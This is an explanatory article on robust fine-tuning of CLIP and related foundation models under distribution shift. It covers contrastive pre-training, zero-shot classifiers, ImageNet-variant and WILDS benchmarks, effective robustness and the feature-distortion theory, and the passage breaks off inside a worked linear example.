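# Robust fine-tuning of foundation models: keeping the pre-trained features that hold up under distribution shift

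## What do fine-tuning, distribution shift and robustness mean for a model like CLIP?

Robust fine-tuning means adapting a pre-trained model to one task while keeping its existing accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. A foundation model is a model pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Fine-tuning continues the training of its weights on labelled data for one of those tasks. The difficulty comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later has to handle. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on photographs from one set of wildlife cameras will eventually receive photographs from other cameras, with different lighting and vegetation. A model is robust to such a shift to the extent that its accuracy holds up.

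Much of the research on this problem uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an image and text model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was unusually robust without any task-specific training, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced that robustness.

### How CLIP turns text into a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

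Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives an N × N table of similarities. N entries belong to true pairs and the remaining N² − N to mismatched ones. The contrastive loss falls when the true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ (a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between the two embeddings) and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature. The loss is then

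$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The right fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

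The temperature, which is learned during training, determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. If an image has similarity 0.30 with one caption and 0.25 with another, the better match gets a probability of 51% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.01, the lowest value the training procedure allowed.

The same machinery gives a classifier for almost any set of classes. To sort pictures into dogs, cats and horses, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the prompts through the text encoder. For a new image $x$ with embedding $g(x)$, and class prompts with embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_K$, the probability of class $k$ is a softmax over the similarities divided by the temperature:

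$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(g(x),\,h_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{\cos(g(x),\,h_m)/\tau}}$$

This classifier is zero-shot because it uses none of the task's labelled images. Radford and colleagues point out that it is also a linear classifier whose weights come from text. The embeddings $h_k$ take the place of the learned weights in a conventional image model, so fine-tuning can start from them.

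CLIP's accuracy depends on how the prompts are worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both construction cranes and the birds. Web captions also rarely consist of a bare class name. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5. With both changes, the largest CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images.

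Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much weaker on other tasks, such as classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects. On most of their datasets, it scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the same image embeddings with all the available labels. The embeddings evidently held information that the text prompts did not extract, and this gap is the practical reason to fine-tune.

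### Linear probing, full fine-tuning and the average loss

Two ways of using labelled images are the reference points for all the others. Both treat the model as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder computes features, which are an internal representation of the image, and the head is the final layer, which turns those features into class scores. Pre-trained features are the ones the model computes before any fine-tuning.

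Linear probing trains only a linear head and keeps the image encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning updates both. The text encoder usually plays no part in either, except to supply the head's starting weights. For example, *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of starting full fine-tuning with the zero-shot classifier as the head.

The usual objective for both is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

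$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the model's output for training image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Practitioners often add a regulariser, a term that discourages certain solutions, such as those with very large weights. Every training image counts equally in the average. If most photographs of one species come from a single camera, the model can lower the loss about as well by recognising that camera's background as by recognising the animal, and the formula does not favour either.

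### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. This definition applies even to a zero-shot model, which was never trained on the fine-tuning data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) find this usage imprecise, so they write "reference" and "shifted" instead in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, but ID and OOD remain the common terms.

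An image can therefore be "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and still be familiar to the model. A painting of a lighthouse is OOD relative to ImageNet, whose annotators were told to collect only photographs, but a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have seen many such paintings. Taori, Dave and colleagues raise this caveat about models trained on Instagram images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), and it applies just as much to CLIP. Some of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise may come from having seen similar images during pre-training.

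Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if researchers produce it by altering existing images, for instance by adding noise or artificial fog, and natural if the images are unmodified but come from a different source. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Research on fine-tuning CLIP mostly uses natural shifts, and two families of tests are common.

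### ImageNet and its five variants

In the first family, researchers fine-tune a model on ImageNet, then test it on ImageNet's held-out images (ID) and on five other collections (OOD) that share some or all of ImageNet's classes.

ImageNet-V2 is a replication of ImageNet's test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original project in using Flickr pictures from a similar period and hiring crowd workers, and assembled 10,000 new test images. They expected models to match their old accuracies, but every model scored lower, typically by 11 to 14 points. Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. Later work, cited in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), gives this some support. It found a statistical bias in how the new set was assembled, and correcting for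 that bias reduced the drop to only 3.6 points. Of the five, V2 is the mildest shift and the closest to ImageNet.

ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, differs much more from ImageNet. It holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The renditions keep the objects' shapes but change their textures. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch makes a similar change by using sketches in place of photographs.

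ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-A also contains photographs, but its makers selected difficult ones by downloading labelled pictures for 200 classes and keeping those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. When a variant covers only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy on the ImageNet images of those same classes, so that the two accuracies are comparable.

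Papers often report a single average over the five test sets, which include a near-copy of ImageNet and a set of images of tattoos and plush toys. The average can hide that a method gains on one set and loses on another.

### WILDS: new cameras and new years

The second family comes from WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gathered shifts that arise in actual use. Each data point is labelled with its domain, meaning the source or condition it came from, such as a camera location, a region or a year. Koh and colleagues treat the training data and the test data as two mixtures of domains. In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in training. In subpopulation shift, all of them do, though some may be rare, and the goal is to do well even on the domain where the model does worst. Two of the ten datasets matter most for CLIP.

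iWildCam consists of 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. The task is to name the animal, with 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and accounts for about a third of the pictures. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. The ID test set comes from those same cameras on other days, and the OOD test set comes from 48 cameras that the model has never seen. This is domain generalisation, and it reflects how ecologists work: they train on existing cameras and then install new ones.

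The score for iWildCam is macro F1. For a single class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

Two models can have the same accuracy but very different macro F1 scores. In a set of 100 photographs, 90 show agoutis (a rodent) and 10 show ocelots. Model A labels every photograph "agouti", which gives it 90% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.95 for agoutis and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is 0.47. Model B finds 5 of the 10 ocelots and mistakes 5 agoutis for ocelots. It also has 90% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.94 for agoutis and 0.50 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is 0.72. Comparing the models by accuracy alone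 doesn't show that Model A is useless for finding ocelots.

How large a distribution shift appears depends on the metric. Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on iWildCam with ERM. Its accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, but its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images that a model must assign to one of 62 categories of building or land use. Each domain is a year paired with one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania. Training uses 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD test uses 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Because the test covers new years in the same regions, FMoW combines domain generalisation over time with subpopulation shift over regions. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst.

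In the ERM baseline of Koh and colleagues, average accuracy on FMoW fell from 59.7% on the old years to 53.0% on the new ones, while accuracy in the worst region fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The worst region in the new years was Africa, where the same model had scored 69.1% on the old years, so neither the region alone nor time alone explains the drop. Africa also supplies far fewer images than most other regions, so the headline worst-region score is based on a small part of the test set.

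A model may score lower on OOD images than on ID images because the OOD images are harder, rather than because of distribution shift. To check this, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the FMoW training images with images from the later years and tested on those same years. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. This 16-point gain is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowers accuracy, and the raw 26-point difference between old and new years overstates the effect.

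Both datasets also come with an OOD validation set, drawn from other cameras or from the years in between. Researchers may tune their settings on this set, but some don't, such as Goyal and colleagues, who tune only on ID data and keep all OOD data for the final test. Older algorithms built for domain shift mostly failed to beat ERM on WILDS.

### Effective robustness

OOD accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of robustness because it almost always rises with ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 percentage points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

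ID and OOD accuracy are very closely linked. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy. On rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line. ID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% on FMoW. Changing a network's size, training time or settings moved it along the line and rarely off it. Adding training data from the same distribution also leaves a model's distance from the line unchanged, which *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats as an established property of these shifts.

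Taori and colleagues turned the line into a yardstick. Let $\beta$ be the baseline trend, a function that takes an ID accuracy and returns the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with that ID accuracy reach. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$ whatever its accuracy, and a positive $\rho$ means the model is more accurate under the shift than its ID accuracy would predict.

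Recht and colleagues fitted a trend for ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2: V2 accuracy ≈ 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2, in percentage points. The table applies this trend to two classifiers built on the same frozen CLIP encoder, using accuracies from Wortsman and colleagues.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | V2 accuracy predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
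| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.4 | +5.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 85.4 | 75.9 | 74.6 | +1.3 |

Training the linear probe raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 points on V2. An ordinary model that improves that much on ImageNet gains about 10 points on V2, so the probe's effective robustness fell from 5.7 to 1.3 even though its V2 accuracy rose. The exact values depend on how the line is fitted. Taori and colleagues fit theirs after a logit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the probe's ImageNet accuracy is slightly above that of any model in the older fit. The fall itself is more certain than its size, because effective robustness would have risen only if the line's slope were below about 0.63, and Recht and colleagues put the slope between 1.07 and 1.19.

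Whether such a loss matters depends on the purpose. For someone who only needs to label V2-like photographs, the linear probe is the better choice because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness measures how much of the advantage that pre-training gave CLIP over ordinary models remains after adaptation. It can also be misleading on its own. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate under that shift than the same network with standard training. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted very low accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness,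 which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention produces, and say that a useful method should improve both.

Before CLIP, hardly anything gave models effective robustness. Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and even that was unreliable. The best such model was 2.1 points above the V2 line, while another, trained on 300 million additional images, was slightly below it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this conclusion is too general, because heavily distorting the training images cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Their objection holds for ImageNet-R, but on V2 and ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from the central technique in that recipe. Zero-shot CLIP was far more robust, closing up to 75%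 of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift across seven natural shifts.

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the baseline line it is measured against, and some shifts have no single line. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so weaker models score near chance on it, while the accuracy of stronger models rises steeply with ID accuracy. The baseline therefore needs two segments with different slopes. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour images from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. iWildCam has one line for models trained from scratch and another for models pre-trained on ImageNet, and the effective robustness of a fine-tuned CLIP model there depends on which is used as the baseline. Work on WILDS, including that of Goyal and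 colleagues, tends to avoid this choice by reporting ID and OOD scores side by side. Readers then have to judge whether an OOD gain is larger than the ID gain alone would predict.

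## How much robustness does fine-tuning cost?

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy there by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points and lowers its average accuracy on the five shifted test sets by 4 or 5 points. The loss varies with the test set, the learning rate, the amount of labelled data and the pre-trained model, and on some tasks the OOD score rises.

### CLIP on ImageNet and its variants

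Wortsman and colleagues adapted a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336, by linear probing and, separately, by full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracies in percent. The zero-shot scores come from a new implementation, so they differ slightly from those of Radford and colleagues.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Change, zero-shot to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
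| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

The mean understates the damage on the harder shifts. Accuracy rises by 6.3 points on V2, the near-copy of ImageNet, but falls by an average of 7.6 points on the other four sets. Most of the overall loss comes from changing the encoder. Full fine-tuning scores one point higher than the linear probe on ImageNet but four points lower on the shifted sets.

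Goyal and colleagues replicated this result with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.4% but lowered its average accuracy over the five shifts from 58.7% to 54.8%. The 95% confidence intervals over five runs were only ±0.1 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the drop.

Some other pre-trained models lose more accuracy under shift, and others lose none on average. Wortsman and colleagues report that BASIC-L, a stronger image and text model from Google, fell from 84.1% to 76.3% on the five shifts while gaining 1.9 points on ImageNet. The average for ALIGN, another Google model, barely moved (74.6% to 75.0%), although its ObjectNet accuracy fell by 6 points. A vision transformer pre-trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million labelled images, improved from 65.3% to 69.8%. These results are only weak evidence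 that stronger models lose more, because BASIC-L was fine-tuned with a different loss and half the ImageNet training data, and the zero-shot classifier for the JFT model relied on class names matched by hand, which may have understated its starting accuracy.

### Learning rate and amount of data

The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each training step. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. In their main comparison, fine-tuning this model lost 4.3 points in total. Some of the apparent loss from fine-tuning is therefore due to the choice of learning rate.

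ID validation accuracy cannot be used to identify the most robust setting, and selecting on it can lead to a less robust model. For example, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 points under shift. This also complicates comparisons between methods, because the OOD score of a baseline tuned only on ID data depends partly on which of several nearly tied settings happens to score highest. If a new method beats such a baseline by two or three OOD points, changing the baseline's learning rate might have produced as large a gain.

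Fine-tuning can reduce robustness much more when labels are scarce. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained new classifiers on CLIP's frozen features using one, five or about 13 labelled images per ImageNet class. Averaged over the three amounts, these classifiers reached 50.8% on ImageNet and 27.5% on the shifted sets, against 67.9% and 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP. The new classifiers did not start from CLIP's text-derived head, so the drops reflect the loss of that head as well as the shortage of labels.

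### WILDS: higher scores and wider gaps

Zero-shot CLIP scores so low on the WILDS datasets that fine-tuning raises its OOD score by a wide margin. The ViT-B/16 results below come from Goyal and colleagues, and the ViT-L/14@336 results come from Wortsman and colleagues. iWildCam scores are macro F1. For FMoW, the ID score is average accuracy and the OOD score is accuracy in the worst-performing region.

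| Dataset and model | Zero-shot ID / OOD | Fine-tuned ID / OOD | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ViT-B/16 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 48.1 / 35.0 | −2.3 | 13.1 |
| iWildCam, ViT-L/14@336 | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | −0.4 | 12.2 |
| FMoW, ViT-B/16 | 20.4 / 18.7 | 68.5 / 39.2 | 1.7 | 29.3 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14@336 | 28.0 / 23.8 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

The fine-tuned model is the better choice for an ecologist with new cameras. Saying that fine-tuning erodes robustness here means that the gap between ID and OOD scores widens or that effective robustness drops, not that the model scores lower on the new cameras.

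The gap is the easier of the two measures to interpret. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on any of the iWildCam cameras and scores about the same on both test sets, which suggests that they are similarly difficult. Fine-tuning opens a gap of 12 or 13 points because much of what the model learns helps only on the cameras it trained on. However, a model that scores around 10 has little room for a gap, and part of the gap on FMoW comes from comparing an average score with the score for the worst region.

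Effective robustness corrects for the rise in ID accuracy. Singh and colleagues fitted a trend line for iWildCam to models pre-trained only on ImageNet, using accuracy averaged over classes. Zero-shot CLIP was 8.5 points above the line. After fine-tuning in two stages (first a linear probe, then the whole model), CLIP was 3.6 points below the line, even though it was about 17 points more accurate on unfamiliar cameras than zero-shot CLIP.

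The 12-point drop is more informative than the negative end value, which depends on the choice of baseline models. Compared with the ResNet-50 of Koh and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned CLIP has almost the same ID macro F1 (48.1 against 47.0) and an OOD score 4 points higher.

The ranking of linear probing and full fine-tuning also reverses on WILDS. On ImageNet's variants, the linear probe kept more accuracy under shift. With ViT-B/16, the linear probe of Goyal and colleagues scored 31.1 OOD on iWildCam, against 35.0 for full fine-tuning, and 30.5 on FMoW, against 39.2. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* attributes full fine-tuning's loss of robustness to distorted features, and finds that linear probing can do better when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. It is doubtful that the pre-trained features are good for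 camera-trap and satellite images.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise found linear probing the least robust of seven strategies across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing scored 61% on the study's measure of OOD robustness, full fine-tuning scored highest at 73%, and the other strategies differed little. These figures compare the strategies only with one another, so they don't show how much robustness a model loses when it is adapted.

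### How effective robustness changes during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every epoch, which shows changes that a comparison of the model before and after training would miss. Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k or on JFT. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

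Effective robustness generally rose early in fine-tuning, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

During the decline, ID and OOD accuracy both keep rising. OOD accuracy just rises more slowly than the trend for ordinary models predicts. Andreassen and colleagues fitted this trend for V2:

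$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{V2}}) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For the CLIP results at the start of this section, the logit formula gives the zero-shot model an effective robustness of 5.8 points, almost the same as the straight-line fit of Recht and colleagues. The fully fine-tuned model scored 86.2% on ImageNet. At that accuracy the formula predicts 76.9% on V2, and the model reached 76.8%. Fine-tuning therefore raised V2 accuracy by 6.3 points but removed all of the model's effective robustness. The straight-line fit would leave 1.3 points of it, but the logit formula matches ordinary models more closely.

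Effective robustness does not require training on captions. Andreassen and colleagues turned a JFT-trained BiT model into a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching JFT's class names to ImageNet's. It was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had the same effective robustness. Effective robustness peaked higher during fine-tuning for larger networks and for larger, more varied pre-training data. Training on ordinary ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised the peak but lowered final accuracy.

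Models with high effective robustness also make different mistakes from ordinary models. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best BiT model got 10% of these right (237 images), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through all 237 images and saw no pattern. Once fine-tuning had converged, BiT's correct and incorrect predictions overlapped with those of ordinary models about as much as ordinary models' predictions did with one another.

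Forgetting the pre-training task doesn't seem to explain the model's loss of robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a replay buffer, which mixes pre-training images into the fine-tuning data. Without replay, the ImageNet accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-18 fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay it kept 63%, but its effective robustness was no better. Keeping the original class labels during fine-tuning didn't help either, nor did varying the difficulty of the examples over time. Stopping when effective robustness peaks preserves it but sacrifices accuracy. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed later that year, was more successful.

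### ImageNet-RIB: does more pre-training data protect a model?

*ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where larger pre-training sets leave a model less robust after fine-tuning, even though they raise the peak. The Robustness Inheritance Benchmark (RIB) fine-tunes a model on one ImageNet variant, tests it on all the others, and repeats this with each variant as the training set. These variants are much smaller than ImageNet.

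For a model fine-tuned on variant $i$, let $A_i^{(j)}$ be its accuracy on variant $j$ and $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ the accuracy before this fine-tuning. With $n$ variants, the robustness improvement (RI) and its mean (mRI) are

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{mRI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RI}_i$$

A negative value means that specialising in one kind of image made the model worse on the others.

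The models' pre-training data range from ImageNet alone to LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image and text pairs. In the main experiments, the mRI was −38.1 points for the LAION-2B model and −38.0 for the one pre-trained on OpenAI's CLIP data, but +1.3 for a model pre-trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation and regularisation. This score penalises models that start high, since a model at 30% cannot lose 38 points, but the pattern also appeared in absolute accuracy. After fine-tuning, zero-shot CLIP models pre-trained on LAION-2B averaged 16.1% on the other variants, compared with 19.0% for those pre-trained on the smaller LAION-400M.

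Losses of this size come mostly from the training settings. The main runs used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with a rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and no longer finished with the lowest OOD accuracy. The 4.8-point loss matches the average loss of CLIP ViT-L/14@336 after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points. The benchmark shows that a very large pre-training set does not protect a model against aggressive fine-tuning on a small dataset, but it is much weaker evidence that such models are worse starting points in general.

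### Attention drift at matched learning rates

If the learning rate has so much influence, comparisons between fine-tuning methods should control for it. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds). On each dataset, Xia ran both methods at the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with five random seeds per rate, for a total of 80 runs.

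Xia then tested each model zero-shot on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 unrelated classes. The original CLIP scored 60.2%. The table shows averages over all learning rates, in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | Method | Accuracy on that dataset | CIFAR-100, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.6 | 45.1 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 8.5 |
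| Pets | LoRA | 70.8 | 58.0 |

The averages overstate LoRA's retention on Pets because they include the lowest learning rate, where it hardly learned the task (19.1% accuracy) and so changed and forgot little. The highest rate gives a fairer comparison because LoRA did learn the task there, reaching 91.9% on Pets while still scoring 51.9% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning's best Pets accuracy at any learning rate was 91.2%, and at that rate its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 5.0%.

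The study also tracked attention, the weights the network uses to combine information from different patches of an image. If patch $p$ gets weight $a_p$ and the weights sum to 1, the entropy $-\sum_p a_p \log a_p$ is higher when attention is spread more widely across patches. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning raised the average entropy by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and cut it by 4.0% at the highest, while LoRA raised it slightly at every rate. The largest changes were in the later layers. On Pets at the highest rate, entropy in the last layer fell by 20.3% with full fine-tuning and 11.5% with LoRA.

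Runs that kept broader attention also kept more CIFAR-100 accuracy, with correlations of 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets. Xia treats attention drift as a sign of change, not its cause, and the data don't support a stronger claim. The correlations pool different methods and learning rates, and larger weight updates could plausibly both narrow attention and damage transfer without one causing the other. With a different CLIP model, ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning on EuroSAT increased attention entropy, meaning that attention became broader.

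CIFAR-100 accuracy measures how well the model still handles other classes, which is different from robustness on the fine-tuned task. The replay experiment of Andreassen and colleagues showed that a model can stay accurate on its old task without retaining effective robustness. A score of 5% also does not prove that the features are gone. Full fine-tuning changed the image embeddings but not the text encoder, so some of the drop may occur because the embeddings no longer line up with the class prompts. A linear probe trained on CIFAR-100 labels could help distinguish lost features from misaligned embeddings.

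## Why does fine-tuning distort pre-trained features?

A fine-tuned model can fail on unfamiliar images even if its features for those images have barely changed. Fine-tuning changes the features of the training images while fitting the head to the changed features. Images unlike the training data keep features closer to the pre-trained ones, which the new head doesn't fit. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this uneven change feature distortion. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, they prove that it causes out-of-distribution errors in a simple linear model, then look for signs of it in real networks.

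### Which features move

In the linear model, an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns $x$ into $k$ features, and the head is a list $v$ of $k$ weights. The prediction is a single number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Pre-training supplies the starting encoder $B_0$, and the head starts at random values or at zero. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ lists the correct outputs, the squared training loss and its gradient with respect to the encoder are

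$$\hat L(v,B) = \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The theory depends on the fact that the gradient with respect to $B$ has $X$ as its last factor. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so gradient updates leave the feature values $Bu$ exactly as they were after pre-training. In directions that the training data cover, the features generally change.

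The encoder and the head also cannot change independently of each other. With very small training steps, the following quantity keeps its starting value throughout fine-tuning:

$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top$$

This is the balancedness invariant. With a single feature, it reduces to $v^2 - \lVert B\rVert^2 = \text{constant}$, so if the head's weight grows in magnitude, $B$ must get longer too. $B$ cannot change in directions absent from the training data, so it grows only in the directions that are present.

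### A worked example

Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the model has one feature, $B_0 = (1,1)/\sqrt2 \approx (0.707, 0.707)$. This feature is perfect because multiplying it by $\sqrt2$ gives the true function. The training data contain only the input $(1,0)$, with output 1, and the head starts at 0.

Linear probing keeps $B_0$ fixed and solves $v \times 0.707 = 1$, which gives $v = \sqrt2$. The model's weights $vB_0$ are then $(1,1)$, which are correct for every input.

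Three conditions determine where fine-tuning ends:

- $B_2$ stays at 0.707, because the training input is zero in the second coordinate.
- $v^2 - B_1^2 - B_2^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so $v^2 = B_1^2 - \tfrac12$.
- The model fits the training data, so $vB_1 = 1$.

Substituting $B_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^4 + \tfrac12 v^2 - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $v^2 \approx 0.781$.

| Method | Head $v$ | Encoder $B$ | Prediction at (1,0) | Prediction at (0,1) |
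|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
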